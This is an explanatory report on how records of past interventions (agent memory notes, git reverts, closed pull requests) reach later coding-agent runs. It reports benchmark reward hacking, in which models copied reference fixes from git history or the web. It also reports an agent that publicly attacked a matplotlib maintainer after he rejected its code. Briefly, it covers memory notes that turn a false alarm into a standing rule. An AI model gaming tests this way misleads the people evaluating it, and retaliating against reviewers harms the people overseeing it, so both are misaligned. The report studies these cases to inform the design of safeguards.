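In software teams, a blocker is anything that stops a task from moving forward, such as a broken dependency, a colleague on holiday, a missing approval or a monitor's denial. A later agent that retrieves only "migration blocked" from a memory store can't tell which of these was the cause. A bare log entry has the same ambiguity, but the stored note carries it across several sessions. Task claims can be ambiguous too, because a claimed but unfinished task might still be in progress, or somebody might have stopped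 the agent halfway.

### Meta's memory agent

Most notes in these systems either stay in a file until an agent opens them or load automatically, whether or not they are relevant. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, tests a third arrangement, in which a second model keeps the notes and decides when to interrupt the agent. Wu and colleagues start from the observation that agents often ignore information they already have. For example, an agent sees a command fail and later tries a nearly identical one, even though the failure may still be in its context window. They call this behavioural state decay.

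Their memory agent watches an unmodified acting agent. In the main experiments it runs at every step and receives the task description, the last eight messages and its own memory bank, which has three components:

B = (s, K, P).

K holds facts that should stay true during the task, such as requirements and file paths. P holds attempts and their outcomes, including failed commands, successful fixes and ruled-out ideas. The status field s holds the memory agent's view of progress, open problems and unresolved risks, and the acting agent never sees it. At each step, the memory agent edits the bank, then either adds a short reminder to the acting agent's next call or adds nothing.

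Wu and colleagues keep the status field private to avoid cluttering the acting agent's context, not to keep secrets from it. The memory agent sees the whole bank, including the status field, when it chooses reminders, so a worry recorded there could still reach the acting agent in a reworded form. Even so, the design shows that a harness can keep notes on an agent's risky behaviour without showing the agent all of them.

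The paper's bank belongs to a single task, so it counts as a trace here only if someone saves it for another run. The results are still relevant because a harness must also set how much of a record to show between runs.

With Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 37.6% to 45.9%, or 7 more tasks out of 85. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, Sonnet's score rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. Opus is the stronger model, so some of this gain could come from its advice and not from the notes. When Opus was both the memory agent and the agent doing the tasks, it gained only 2 tasks out of 85 on Terminal-Bench and 7 out of 278 on τ²-Bench.

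A further comparison on τ²-Bench supports the same conclusion. Wu and colleagues removed the memory bank and had Opus comment on only the recent messages. Judging from the percentages they report, Sonnet then solved 169 of the 278 tasks, compared with 170 with the full system and 153 with no help. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that weights the three industries equally, and on that measure the full system leads by 64.3% to 61.0%. But its advantage comes mostly from the airline tasks, of which there are only 50, and the version without a bank did better in telecoms.

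The acting agent solved about 163 tasks when it saw the entire bank at every step, fewer than with any other form of memory or advice. Each task was a single conversation, so chance could explain differences this small, but they are consistent with Anthropic's warning that agents follow long instruction files less reliably.

Wu and colleagues also read individual runs. In one airline case, a customer claimed Gold status, but the records showed a Regular member. Sonnet alone paid compensation on the customer's word. When Sonnet ran with the memory agent, the memory agent reminded it to rely on verified records. The memory agent also sometimes presented a guess too confidently or raised a needless concern that led to extra checking, as one would expect if it passed on false positives as rules. A weaker memory agent can lower performance. Without special training, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B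 reduced the acting agent's average score on the validation tasks slightly, from 0.709 without a memory agent to 0.693. After training, it raised the score to 0.734.

### Private notes and shared notes

Suppose a false positive leads Monday's agent to write that the company forbids uploads to its own storage. If the agent writes this in auto memory, the mistake affects one developer's runs on one machine, and only that developer is likely to find it. If the agent writes it in a progress file in the repository, it can mislead every agent that works on the project, but more people can also correct it because the file is under version control with the code.

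A correct warning can instead reach too few agents. If only one developer's machine holds the note that production migrations are off limits, a colleague's agent may attempt one the same day. Facts that apply to everyone, such as this ban, therefore belong in a shared file. Remarks about one person's preferences or way of checking work do not, though the Opus 4.7 note mixed them with facts that apply to everyone.

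Users can also weaken this boundary through settings. Anthropic lets them move the memory folder or share one between projects, and with a shared folder, a note about the shop's database could load during unrelated work. A settings file that comes with a repository can also choose the folder, once the user trusts the project. If the user has blocked reads outside the project, Claude Code ignores that choice, so the repository's author cannot use it to supply Claude's memories.

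### The agent's account and the monitor's record

An agent has information about what it was trying to achieve with a blocked action and what it did next, while its monitor has information about which rule the action matched. Claude Code's classifier never receives the agent's explanations, so its verdict on the migration could cite a rule about production but not the agent's reasons for choosing the live database.

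The agent's account is more useful than a monitor's record for continuing the work, but it depends on what the agent chooses to write. The agent may record nothing, turn a single denial into a general rule, or describe the event in a way that favours what it did. It may do so without intending to mislead, as was probably the case with the cut quotation in the Opus 4.7 note. A monitor's record is more uniform because the harness stores a verdict whether or not the agent thinks it worth keeping.

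In May 2026 Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming for Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), the agents go over recent events, look for recurring mistakes and store memories for future tasks. Reviewing many sessions could reveal that a supposed rule came from a single false alarm, which the user overrode a minute later. But if an agent mistook repeated false alarms for its own recurring mistake, the review could make the error last longer.

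A more dependable note would copy the monitor's verdict word for word and add the date, what the agent was trying to do, and how the user responded. The exact wording matters because Claude Code's memory files normally outlast its transcripts. Two months after Monday's block, the agent's summary may be the only account left on the developer's machine, with no denial message to check it against.

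## Reverted commits and git history

Git records every committed change to the code, including changes that no agent or developer wrote down in a memory file. Claude Code's memory omits decisions that the git history already shows, so the history may be the only record that an engineer reversed an agent's change. How much a later run can find in the history depends on how the engineer undid the change.

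### What git records

A commit is a snapshot of the whole project, stored with its author, a message and the identifiers of the commits directly before it. A branch is a named pointer to one commit, and a reader can follow the identifiers back through the branch's history. Moving or deleting a pointer never deletes a commit, as Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026). A commit that no pointer leads to is unreachable, and git deletes it only during a later cleanup.

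Git history records only committed work. It doesn't show that a monitor denied a command before it ran, and it keeps no copy of uncommitted edits that a developer discarded. The history therefore mainly covers interventions made after the agent has committed its work.

Suppose Monday's agent committed its migration script to the online shop's main branch, the script added a column to the production database, and an engineer reverted the commit that evening. Reverting the commit removes the script from the code but leaves the column in the database. Unless the engineer also removes the column, Tuesday's run will find it there with nothing in the current code to explain it.

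### Three ways to undo a commit

A revert adds a new commit that undoes the changes from an earlier one. Both commits stay in the history, where anyone who reads the branch can see them. According to GitLab's *Revert and undo changes*, reverting is safer than resetting, partly because a developer can later restore the change by reverting the revert.

A reset moves the branch pointer back to an earlier commit. If the branch contains commits A, B and C and the engineer resets it to A, a run that later reads the branch's log won't see B or C. Git still saves the old position locally as ORIG_HEAD and adds an entry to the reflog, which Git's manual describes as a log of when branches and other references changed in the local repository.

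Developers can also rewrite history, for instance by dropping a commit from the middle of a branch or merging several into one. Git then creates replacement commits and moves the branch to them, but the old commits remain on the developer's machine, as they do after a reset. GitLab warns that if the old commits had already reached a server, people can still open them by identifier until a cleanup runs, and that the cleanup does not remove any commit that another reference points to. Colleagues who downloaded the old commits also keep their copies.

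| Method | What it leaves | How long by default | In a fresh clone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | The original commit and its inverse | As long as the branch's history | Yes |
| Reset of local commits | Unreachable commits, a reflog entry and ORIG_HEAD | About 30 days, then until a cleanup | No |
| Rewritten history | The old commits, locally and perhaps on a server | About 30 days locally; on a server, until a cleanup | Normally no |
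| Discarding uncommitted edits | Nothing | Not applicable | No |

According to the manual for Git's cleanup command, reflog entries last 90 days by default, but only 30 if the branch no longer leads to the commit they refer to, which is usually the case after a reset. The cleanup keeps a commit while its reflog entry exists. Once the entry has expired, the cleanup can delete the commit if it is more than two weeks old. Automatic cleanups start only when a repository has roughly 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 pack files, so in a project with little activity the commit may remain for well over a month.

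A fresh clone, a new copy downloaded from the server, contains none of these remnants. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* explains that cloning downloads a project's entire history, including files added in one commit and deleted in the next, but not unreachable commits. An agent that starts in the cloud from a full clone can therefore find commits that were reverted but not commits that were discarded by a reset. An agent on the developer's own machine might find both. Some systems use a shallow clone, which has only the most recent commits, so even a revert is missing once enough newer commits follow it.

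Two common practices make the record less complete than it looks. Many teams squash a branch into a single commit when they merge it. If an agent made a mistake on that branch and the developer reverted it there, the main branch shows neither the mistake nor the revert. Engineers also have strong reason to erase some of the most serious mistakes, such as leaked passwords and keys, from the history altogether. A revert would leave the secret readable in every clone, so GitLab describes how to rewrite past commits to delete it.

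### What a revert contains

Git's default message for a revert has a title made up of the word "Revert" and the title of the original commit. According to Git's manual, the body begins "This reverts", followed by the full identifier of the undone commit. A later run can use that identifier to open the original commit and see who made it, when, and which lines changed. It can also compare the two commits to check whether the revert undid everything or only part of the change. If either message includes an issue number or a link to a pull request, the run can follow it to a discussion that may contain the reason for the revert.

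The default message leaves out the reason, so a reader learns it only if the engineer adds it, and many don't. *Lore* (2026), a paper on commit messages for agents, criticises the most widely used convention, in which a message has a type, a scope and a short description. A reader of "fix(auth): handle expired token refresh" learns what happened but very little about why the code developed that way. Agents that write their own messages tend to summarise the changed lines, which a reader could see anyway. According to *Lore*, the format leaves this gap because it dates from a time when only humans read commit messages, and they explained the rest to each other in meetings and reviews. *Lore* proposes giving messages a fixed structure so that they carry knowledge an agent can use.

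A later run also has to check whether the revert still stands. Suppose the engineer reverted Monday's script because the release was not ready, then restored it on Wednesday by reverting the revert. If a run on Thursday searched for "revert" and read only the first result, it would conclude that the project had rejected a change that it now includes.

### How much a bare revert implies

Some simple arithmetic shows what a reason in the message is worth. Suppose that agents make 1,000 commits in a project and engineers revert 50 of them. Five of the 50 had broken a company policy, for example by changing a production system without approval. The other 45 had ordinary causes, such as a failed test or a change of plan. A run that finds one of these reverts, and knows nothing else about it, should put the chance of a policy breach at

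5 / 50 = 10%.

If engineers caught every breach, a commit picked at random had a 0.5% chance of being one. A reverted commit was 20 times more likely to be a breach, but that is still only a 10% chance. A run that treated every revert as a prohibition would be wrong nine times out of ten.

If the revert message names the policy check that the commit failed, the commit almost certainly breached the policy, because an engineer has little reason to mention the check when reverting for another cause. The check could still have been wrong. A monitor's false positive can lead to a revert as easily as to a denial, and the message would look the same as if the breach were real.

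Informative messages also make the uninformative ones easier to interpret. If engineers name the check in four of the five policy cases, 46 bare reverts remain and only one of them followed a breach, so the chance that a bare revert followed a breach falls from 10% to about 2%. A run can infer this only if it knows that the team usually gives policy reasons, which it could learn by reading a few dozen earlier reverts.

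The example's revert rate of 5% is higher than the rate in public projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. At 1.1%, developers would revert 11 of the example's 1,000 commits. The chance that a bare revert reflected a breach would still be 10% if one in ten reverts were policy cases, but it would be 45% if there were still five policy cases. The overall revert rate therefore matters less than the mix of reasons for reverting, which a company would have to find out from its own records. A census of public code also misses work that developers reset before sharing it.

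### Agents that looked for answers in the history

The clearest evidence that agents consult old commits for useful facts comes from coding benchmarks. SWE-bench gives an agent a bug report and a real project as it stood before developers fixed the bug, then grades the agent's patch with the tests from the original fix. In 2025 Jacob Kahn reported in an issue on the benchmark's repository that agents could find the fix in the project's history. Engineers usually build such a task by cloning the project and resetting it to an old commit, which moves the branch pointer but leaves the later commits in the repository.

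SWE-bench has since removed later commits from its task images, the packaged environments in which agents work. The same leak occurred in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the score of a model in training at the AI company Poolside jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. The model had found reference solutions in unpruned git history.

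That model was being trained with reinforcement learning and was rewarded whenever its patch passed the tests. An agent that copies the fix earns the same reward as one that works it out, so training reinforces whichever approach succeeds. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which another model, Qwen3-32B, searched the history for fixes more and more as it trained on uncleaned images.

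*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, measured how often a finished model copies existing fixes. Jain had a second model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without showing it which had passed. In 57% of the runs, Opus found the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, or about 66 runs, it took the fix from the task's git history, which was already on the agent's disk.

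Jain then closed both sources and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points and Composer 2.5 lost 7.5. Because Jain closed both sources at once, these drops don't show how much the history alone contributed. Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that attempts increased when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

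Opus also seems to have often looked up fixes it did not need. Jain's auditor found that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, or about 55 points of its 87% score. Closing both sources lowered that score by only 14 points, so Opus could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of the benchmark, reports a similar pattern. A frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked. If agents consult records mainly because they are easy to reach, a trace could influence even a run that had met no difficulty.

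Gui found that most of the models tested still looked for ready-made answers in repositories with a cleaned history, mainly on hard tasks, though Opus 4.8 did not.

In one of Jain's cases, an agent was working on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line tool for processing data. It tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but the task image dated from after the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent concluded that developers had already solved the problem and began searching for their solution. It had inferred a past event from a program that nobody had installed as a record. Tuesday's run could reason the same way from the unexplained database column.

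All these agents were looking for answers, and none of the studies measured whether agents look for past interventions. A benchmark agent has an unusually strong reason to search, because someone has already solved its problem and copying the solution would earn full marks. An agent building a new feature has no finished answer to find, and could use an old revert only as a warning. The benchmarks therefore show that agents can find and use a relevant commit among thousands, but they give little indication of how often an agent would come across a revert of an earlier run's work.

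In *What You Deleted Is Invisible to Your Coding Agent*, Tian Pan argues that most agents work from the current files and consult the git history only when someone asks, so they bring back what the team removed on purpose. For example, an agent sees that the code lacks a small formatting function and writes one, a week after a developer deleted a similar function because it duplicated a library. It reinstalls a date library that the team replaced six months earlier, or restores a test that someone removed for being unreliable. In each case, the agent reasons correctly from the files it has read but doesn't know about the team's earlier decision.

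Pan bases these patterns on experience and gives no counts. Pan overstates the case in writing that a deleted file leaves no trace an agent can see, because the git history records the deletion and a full clone includes that history. Pan's second argument, that the history can omit the reason for a change, is stronger. A commit titled "remove unused payment idempotency layer" records that a developer removed a safeguard against double charging, but not that the team added it because customers had been charged twice, if they discussed that incident only in chat.

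### Tools that bring commits to the agent

If agents seldom open the git history unprompted, software can show them the relevant parts. Augment Code's *Context Engine. Now with full Commit history* (2025) describes a feature that indexes recent commits on the current branch. A small language model summarizes each commit in a few sentences, covering its goal, the functions it changed and any useful search terms. When a request matches a commit, the feature adds the commit's summary, message, author and date to the agent's prompt. Augment Code expects this to help an agent repeat an earlier kind of edit, such as adding a feature flag, without missing a file. Because the index follows the current branch, it would include a recent revert but not commits that a developer had removed with `git reset`.

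Ctxo, an open-source indexing tool, looks for reverts in particular. According to its *Git Intent & Anti-Patterns*, the tool gives an agent a list of all the commits that touched each file and a second list of those labelled anti-patterns. A commit is labelled an anti-pattern if its message has a standard revert title or contains any of a set of words and phrases, such as "rollback", "undone" and "remove broken". The developers would rather flag too much than miss an incident. They acknowledge that a commit about an "undo button" will also match, and expect the agent to read the message before drawing a conclusion.

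The label "anti-pattern" is too strong for most reverts. In the example above, Ctxo would apply it to all 50 reverts, including the 45 with ordinary causes. It would also apply it to a commit that reverts a revert, even though that commit means the team accepted the change after all. Because Ctxo tracks commits by file, a warning about one function can also appear for another function in the same file. An agent that follows the developers' advice and reads the commit messages will recognise some of these cases, if the messages give reasons.

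Researchers have also used old commits to help agents find the right place in the code. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) gives an agent a searchable store of past commits with their messages, dates, changes and linked issues. The agent enters a description of its problem and receives the commits whose messages match best, along with the files they modified. If an earlier bug had similar symptoms, the files in its fix are a good place to start. This search could return a revert along with the commit it undid, since git copies the original commit's title into the revert's title.

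Rekal, a tool by Frank Guo, supplies the missing reasons by storing the agent's sessions in the repository. *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (Guo, 2026) describes an engineer who interrupts an agent on Monday to stop it retrying failed deliveries at a fixed interval, because the retries would all arrive at once when the receiving service recovered. The agent changes its method and the work is merged. After the commit, Rekal saves the conversation and the names of the tools and files involved, removes secrets, and links the session to the commit. It tags the interruption as human steering and ranks such passages higher in later searches. When an agent asks about fixed intervals on Friday, Rekal returns the engineer's own words.

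This makes an indirect trace explicit, but only for some interventions. Rekal shares a session with the team only if its commit reached the main branch, because Guo wants the shared memory to contain work that has passed review and testing. If a monitor blocked Monday's migration and the developer then abandoned the branch, the record would stay on that developer's machine. Only corrections that led to accepted work would reach colleagues' agents.

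Guo also measured how well searches of saved transcripts find the right session, and the results suggest how easily an agent could find an old denial. The score is 1 if the right session always comes first in the results and approaches 0 as it falls down the list. On a collection of about 1,400 sessions, a plain keyword search of the raw transcript files scored 0.005. Separating the conversation from the tool output raised this to 0.021, and Guo's best configuration reached about 0.31. A search for an unusual phrase would do better than these averages, but an agent that knows only roughly what it is looking for will probably miss the right session in the raw files.

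Showing an agent more history does not always help it. Guo found that answers got worse when Rekal added old sessions to a good description of the project without first checking that the sessions were relevant. The test had only 15 questions for each of two projects, and Guo treats the results as indications. The results agree with the finding at Meta that an agent did worst when it saw its whole memory bank at every step. With reverts, the likely harm is that an irrelevant warning makes the agent avoid a sound method.

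*AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests whether agents can divide one large change into a sensible series of commits. It notes that the history one agent leaves can become context for another, but does not test how that history affects the second agent. Nobody has shown that a better-organised history leads to better work by later agents.

### Removing the history

Benchmark designers responded to the leaks by restricting what agents could read, some more strictly than others. Poolside pruned everything outside the current branch but left that branch's history readable. Before each run, Cursor's harness deletes the git folder and starts a new repository with a single commit, then restores the real history for scoring. It also blocks network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Dan and colleagues removed the fixes from the history in their task images and let agents reach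 only the server that runs the model.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests memory systems on real project histories, instructs the agent not to read logs, old versions or other copies of the project. The agent may use git only to check the status of its files and compare its current edits. Such an instruction is easy to add and leaves the repository intact, but it works only if the agent complies. When Adams and colleagues told a model that was especially prone to copying not to use solutions from other branches, tags or logs, copying decreased but did not stop. They still recommend the instruction because it makes clear what counts as cheating, so it is fair to penalise a model that cheats anyway.

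Each restriction also takes away something engineers use. Developers read old commits to find when a fault first appeared, why a parameter has an odd name, and how a colleague made a similar change. Gui's study of cheating counts routine reading of the full history as honest work, even when it happens to bring up a later commit. Poolside had trouble blocking GitHub because its setup needed the site to install software and agents had good reasons to read the source code of libraries they depended on.

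Jain limits the remedy to tests built from old public projects, where the history may contain the answer. Cursor prefers tests from private code, so that agents can use their tools as they would at work. A company's own repository has no test answers to protect, and whether to hide past interventions from its agents is a separate question. If the company removed every branch except main, Tuesday's run could still read the revert of Monday's migration script in main's history. If it instead started a fresh repository with a single commit, the run would find neither the script nor the revert, and might well write the same migration again.

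## Closed pull requests, tickets and review comments

When a reviewer rejects an agent's work, the changes normally never reach the main branch, so searching that branch's history for reverts will not find them. The record is in the closed pull request on the code-hosting service, where the reviewer may have explained the decision. But reviewers often close agents' pull requests without giving a reason, and the reasons they do give are rarely about safety.

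### What remains after a refusal

GitHub keeps the description, proposed changes, comments and reviews of a pull request closed without merging. GitLab does the same for merge requests, its name for pull requests. GitHub also keeps the proposed commits if the developer deletes the branch, because it stores them under a separate reference. An ordinary clone does not download that reference, so an agent has to fetch it by name or look up the pull request.

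A pull request's page also shows the results of automated checks, such as tests and builds. A failed check is a useful trace while its log exists, because the log usually identifies the test that failed. GitHub's own system for running checks deletes logs after 90 days by default, after which a reader may learn only that something failed.

Tickets contain less information. A developer can close a GitHub issue as "not planned", and many teams that use the issue tracker Jira have a "Won't Do" resolution. Neither label shows whether the work was forbidden or the team lacked time. However, a person who overrules GitHub's code scanner by dismissing an alert is asked for a reason, with choices such as "false positive", "used in tests" and "won't fix". A run that finds "won't fix" can infer that the team decided to accept the warning, but not that the code is safe.

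Anyone who can read a repository on GitHub can normally read its pull requests, reviews and issues. Many agents do this through gh, GitHub's command-line tool, which has the permissions of the logged-in account. Listing scanner alerts generally requires write access or a token with a specific security permission, so an agent with ordinary read access could open Monday's closed pull request but not a dismissed alert about the same code. Jira needs a separate login or connection.

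### How many pull requests reviewers refuse

Most figures on refusals come from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub between January and August 2025. Researchers usually study only the pull requests to projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) counted 33,596 of these. Developers had merged 71% of them, and some of the rest were still open.

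*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) excludes pull requests that were still open. Its acceptance rates imply that developers closed about 23% of agents' pull requests without merging them, compared with 17% of people's. The share was 14% for Codex, which opened two thirds of the agents' pull requests, and about 45% for both Copilot and Cognition's Devin. These differences partly reflect the tasks and projects people used each agent for. The models are more than a year old, so current rejection rates may be quite different.

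Developers reject agents' bug fixes more often than most of their other work. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that developers rejected 1,497 of 3,225 fixes from four agents, or 46%. They left out Codex, whose high acceptance rate would have lowered the rejection rate.

### How often the reason is on record

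A fourth study, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026), covered only requests with at least one human comment. All four teams read samples of rejected requests and tried to work out why each had failed.

| Study | Rejected agent requests sampled | Share without a reason | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69% | No explanation in the discussion |
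| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306, all bug fixes | 49% | No clear reason in comments, check results or linked material |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 38% | No meaningful human involvement |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353, all with human comments | 33% | No reason visible in comments, check results or the way the request closed |

The figures differ mainly because the teams counted different things. A pull request rejected with a failed test and no comment would count as unexplained in the first study but could count as explained in the second or fourth. A later run should therefore read the check results as well as the discussion. Even then, it may find no explanation for a third or more of rejected pull requests.

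Nakashima and colleagues found that 62% of rejected human pull requests were also closed without an explanation, compared with 69% of rejected agent pull requests. The sample included only 109 rejected human requests, so the difference could be due to chance.

Some records also disappear. Ehsani and colleagues could no longer open 38 of their 600 requests, because of deletion or archiving.

Readers can disagree even when there is plenty to read. The first two labellers in the study by Abujadallah and colleagues disagreed on 93 of 306 requests and needed a third person to help settle them. Agreement was much higher in the study by Peralta and colleagues, where labellers only had to decide whether the agent had failed, the project's workflow had ended the request, or the cause was unknown. An agent would probably also find it easier to tell whether its predecessor's code was at fault than to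 identify the exact objection.

### Why most refusals are not safety interventions

After setting aside the missing and unreviewed requests, Ehsani and colleagues had 334 explained refusals. Most of these pull requests were refused because they duplicated other work (142) or failed tests or builds (99). Another 24 proposed features that the project's maintainers did not want, and in nine the agent did not follow the reviewer's instructions. Four raised concerns about licensing or ownership, the nearest reason to an authorisation problem.

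None of the four studies has a category for safety. One reason may be that a pull request is a request for permission to change the product. A reviewer can decline a dangerous change in the same way as a clumsy one, and a researcher may file both under "incorrect". A command that deletes a production database never goes through pull request review, so closed pull requests are a poor place to look for the kind of block that a monitor issues.

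Many pull requests are closed without anyone judging them. Devin closes its own requests after a week without activity, and inactivity explained 32% of its rejected requests in the sample that Nakashima and colleagues read. A later run might treat such a closure as a rejection of the approach by the maintainers, when possibly nobody had looked at the request.

Real maintainers' judgements vary too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 agent-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them who had written each one. They would have merged only about 68% of the human patches. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a project would never accept a change, particularly if the objection was about style. On METR's review form, maintainers could refuse a patch only because it did not work, broke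 other code or was of poor quality, so the study could not have found refusals over authorisation.

If an agent's run on Tuesday finds that someone closed the migration pull request from Monday's run without comment, it should first look for a failed check or a replacement pull request. If it finds neither, it knows only that this version was not merged, and it should ask the developer before proposing the same change again.

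### Agents that searched GitHub for a solution

Agents sometimes look through pull requests and issues without being told to. Superconductor, which makes a shared workspace for developers and coding agents, built a private benchmark from ten of its own merged pull requests. Agents received a specification and had to write the feature themselves. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* reports an audit of 339 attempts, in which 49 agents retrieved the original solution. Of those, 32 reused it directly and 17 consulted it while writing their own version.

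Most of the 49 found the solution through git alone. Twelve went to GitHub, using gh or the site's search. Ten of them ran xAI's Grok 4.5 and two ran Cursor's Composer 2.5. In one log, the agent opened an issue, searched other issues and listed pull requests until it found the right one.

These twelve attempts are only 3.5% of the total, and in them the agent was looking for merged work rather than refusals. But an agent that lists pull requests to find a solution may also find closed ones on the same subject. Superconductor stopped the searches by removing later history and blocking GitHub. In ordinary work, those measures would also prevent the agent from reading any reviewer's explanation.

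### Products that turn reviews into guidance

A run is more likely to benefit from an earlier review if software has extracted the lesson. Copilot Memory, a GitHub feature in public preview, stores facts about a repository that Copilot's agents find as they work. In an example from GitHub (2026), Copilot finds during a pull request review that three files must always have the same version number, and saves that fact. Another Copilot agent that later edits one of the files uses the saved fact to update the others.

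According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot can also learn facts from pull requests that developers closed without merging. Each fact includes citations to supporting code. Before using a fact, Copilot checks its citations against the current branch and ignores the fact if the code no longer supports it. This prevents an agent from relying on a function that existed only in an unmerged pull request.

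The same check probably removes many lessons from rejected pull requests. If a reviewer closes a pull request because the team does not want a particular date library, the library never enters the code, so there may be no code to cite for the rule "do not use this library". Unless the team writes the rule in a file that Copilot can cite, the next agent could propose the library again. Copilot Memory is therefore better suited to recording how a project works than what its reviewers have rejected.

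Copilot deletes a fact after 28 days without use, even if it is a correct warning about a task that comes up twice a year. Facts are available to everyone who uses Copilot Memory in the repository, so a mistaken one can mislead a whole team. GitHub limits this risk by creating facts only from the activity of users with write access and by letting the repository's owners delete them. Since May 2026, according to GitHub (2026), the permission prompt for storing a memory also shows whether it will be private or visible to all contributors.

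JetBrains, which makes programming tools, took its lessons from accepted work. Its *How We Taught AI Agents to See the Bigger Picture* begins with an agent that had to move several classes in TeamCity, the company's build and testing server, from an old database interface to a new one. The agent's code passed its tests, but a senior engineer found that it had kept the old design around the new calls. The agent had copied the old design because old code was more common in the project.

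The team first showed agents examples of accepted migrations, then wrote rules based on them, and finally built CommitAtlas, an internal tool that automates the process. CommitAtlas imports commits into a database and has a language model describe each one from its message and changes. An agent can then ask how to carry out a migration and receive a short guide with examples and links to the original commits. JetBrains reports fewer rejected pull requests but gives no figures.

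JetBrains mentions review comments as a source of knowledge, but the tool it describes reads commits. An agent would learn from these which design the team now prefers, but not that a reviewer had refused the alternative, or why. Knowing the preferred design is enough for many coding conventions, but not for a ban on touching production, because no accepted commit shows what agents must not do.

Abujadallah and colleagues recommend listing unacceptable approaches in the instruction file that agents read. This covers both cases. Someone has to notice the refusal and write the rule, but they can include the reason and remove the rule when it no longer applies.

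### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun and running on OpenClaw publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh after he closed its pull request. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The case is unusual among closed pull requests because the refusal was about authorisation rather than quality.

The agent had proposed a small speed improvement. Its first version replaced 52 uses of a function across 20 files and failed the automated checks. In *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on its blog, the agent explained that the replacement did not work for arrays of mixed dimensions. It had cut the change to nine replacements in four files, which passed, and it sensibly decided to test locally in future.

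The issue the agent had chosen was labelled "Good first issue", a label projects use for simple tasks that suit newcomers (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the pull request, explaining that the issue was for human contributors. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human who can demonstrate an understanding of any new code, and that closing the request was routine.

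The agent searched Shambaugh's record of contributions and published a post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It then linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the commands the agent used, including one that retrieved the pull request's state and comments. The agent quoted the stated reason for the closure, but recorded the closure as "Purely based on contributor identity". It listed "Fight back" among its lessons, and later apologised.

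It is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own. Its anonymous operator told Shambaugh that they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. They said they usually answered the agent's questions about comments with instructions like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which included the line "Don't stand down". Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

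### One run or several

The public evidence doesn't show whether the run that submitted the code also wrote the attack. Shambaugh found from the account's GitHub activity that the agent worked continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. That could be one long run, but a series of short runs would leave much the same pattern.

The operator of Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, had told it to schedule regular jobs that used gh to check for mentions and respond to issues. According to OpenClaw's documentation, scheduled jobs can continue in the agent's main session or run in a separate one. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents that wake about every 30 minutes and receive or read stored files, including a personality file, a memory file and daily logs. In its personality file, Rathbun was told that it would "wake up fresh" in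 each session and that its files were its memory.

Some details in *Two Hours of War* connect the two posts. It mentions that the agent had trouble locating the gh program and had to replace a comment with a bad link. The pull request alone would not have shown the trouble with gh, so the run that wrote the second post had probably either made the attack itself or read notes about it. The post also describes the submission and the attack as one two-hour stretch of work, and mentions a script the agent wrote to check that its change was safe. This is some evidence for a single run, but a later run could have taken the same account from stored notes. Public logs cover the agent's activity on GitHub but not its sessions.

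Stored files could have influenced the attack in either case. If the attack came from a new run, that run would have got its combative instructions from the personality file and its grievance from the closed pull request, without needing any memory of writing the code.

Any later run could have found two accounts of the refusal. Shambaugh writes that he meant his reply on the pull request mostly for future agents that read the page, to help them understand the project's norms and contribute productively. The agent wrote on its blog that some maintainers block AI submissions whatever their merit and that an agent should resist. The operator had told the agent to use the blog to reflect on improvements, so a later run had some reason to consult it, but nobody has shown that one did. Shambaugh reports no further attacks, although the agent went on submitting code to other projects.

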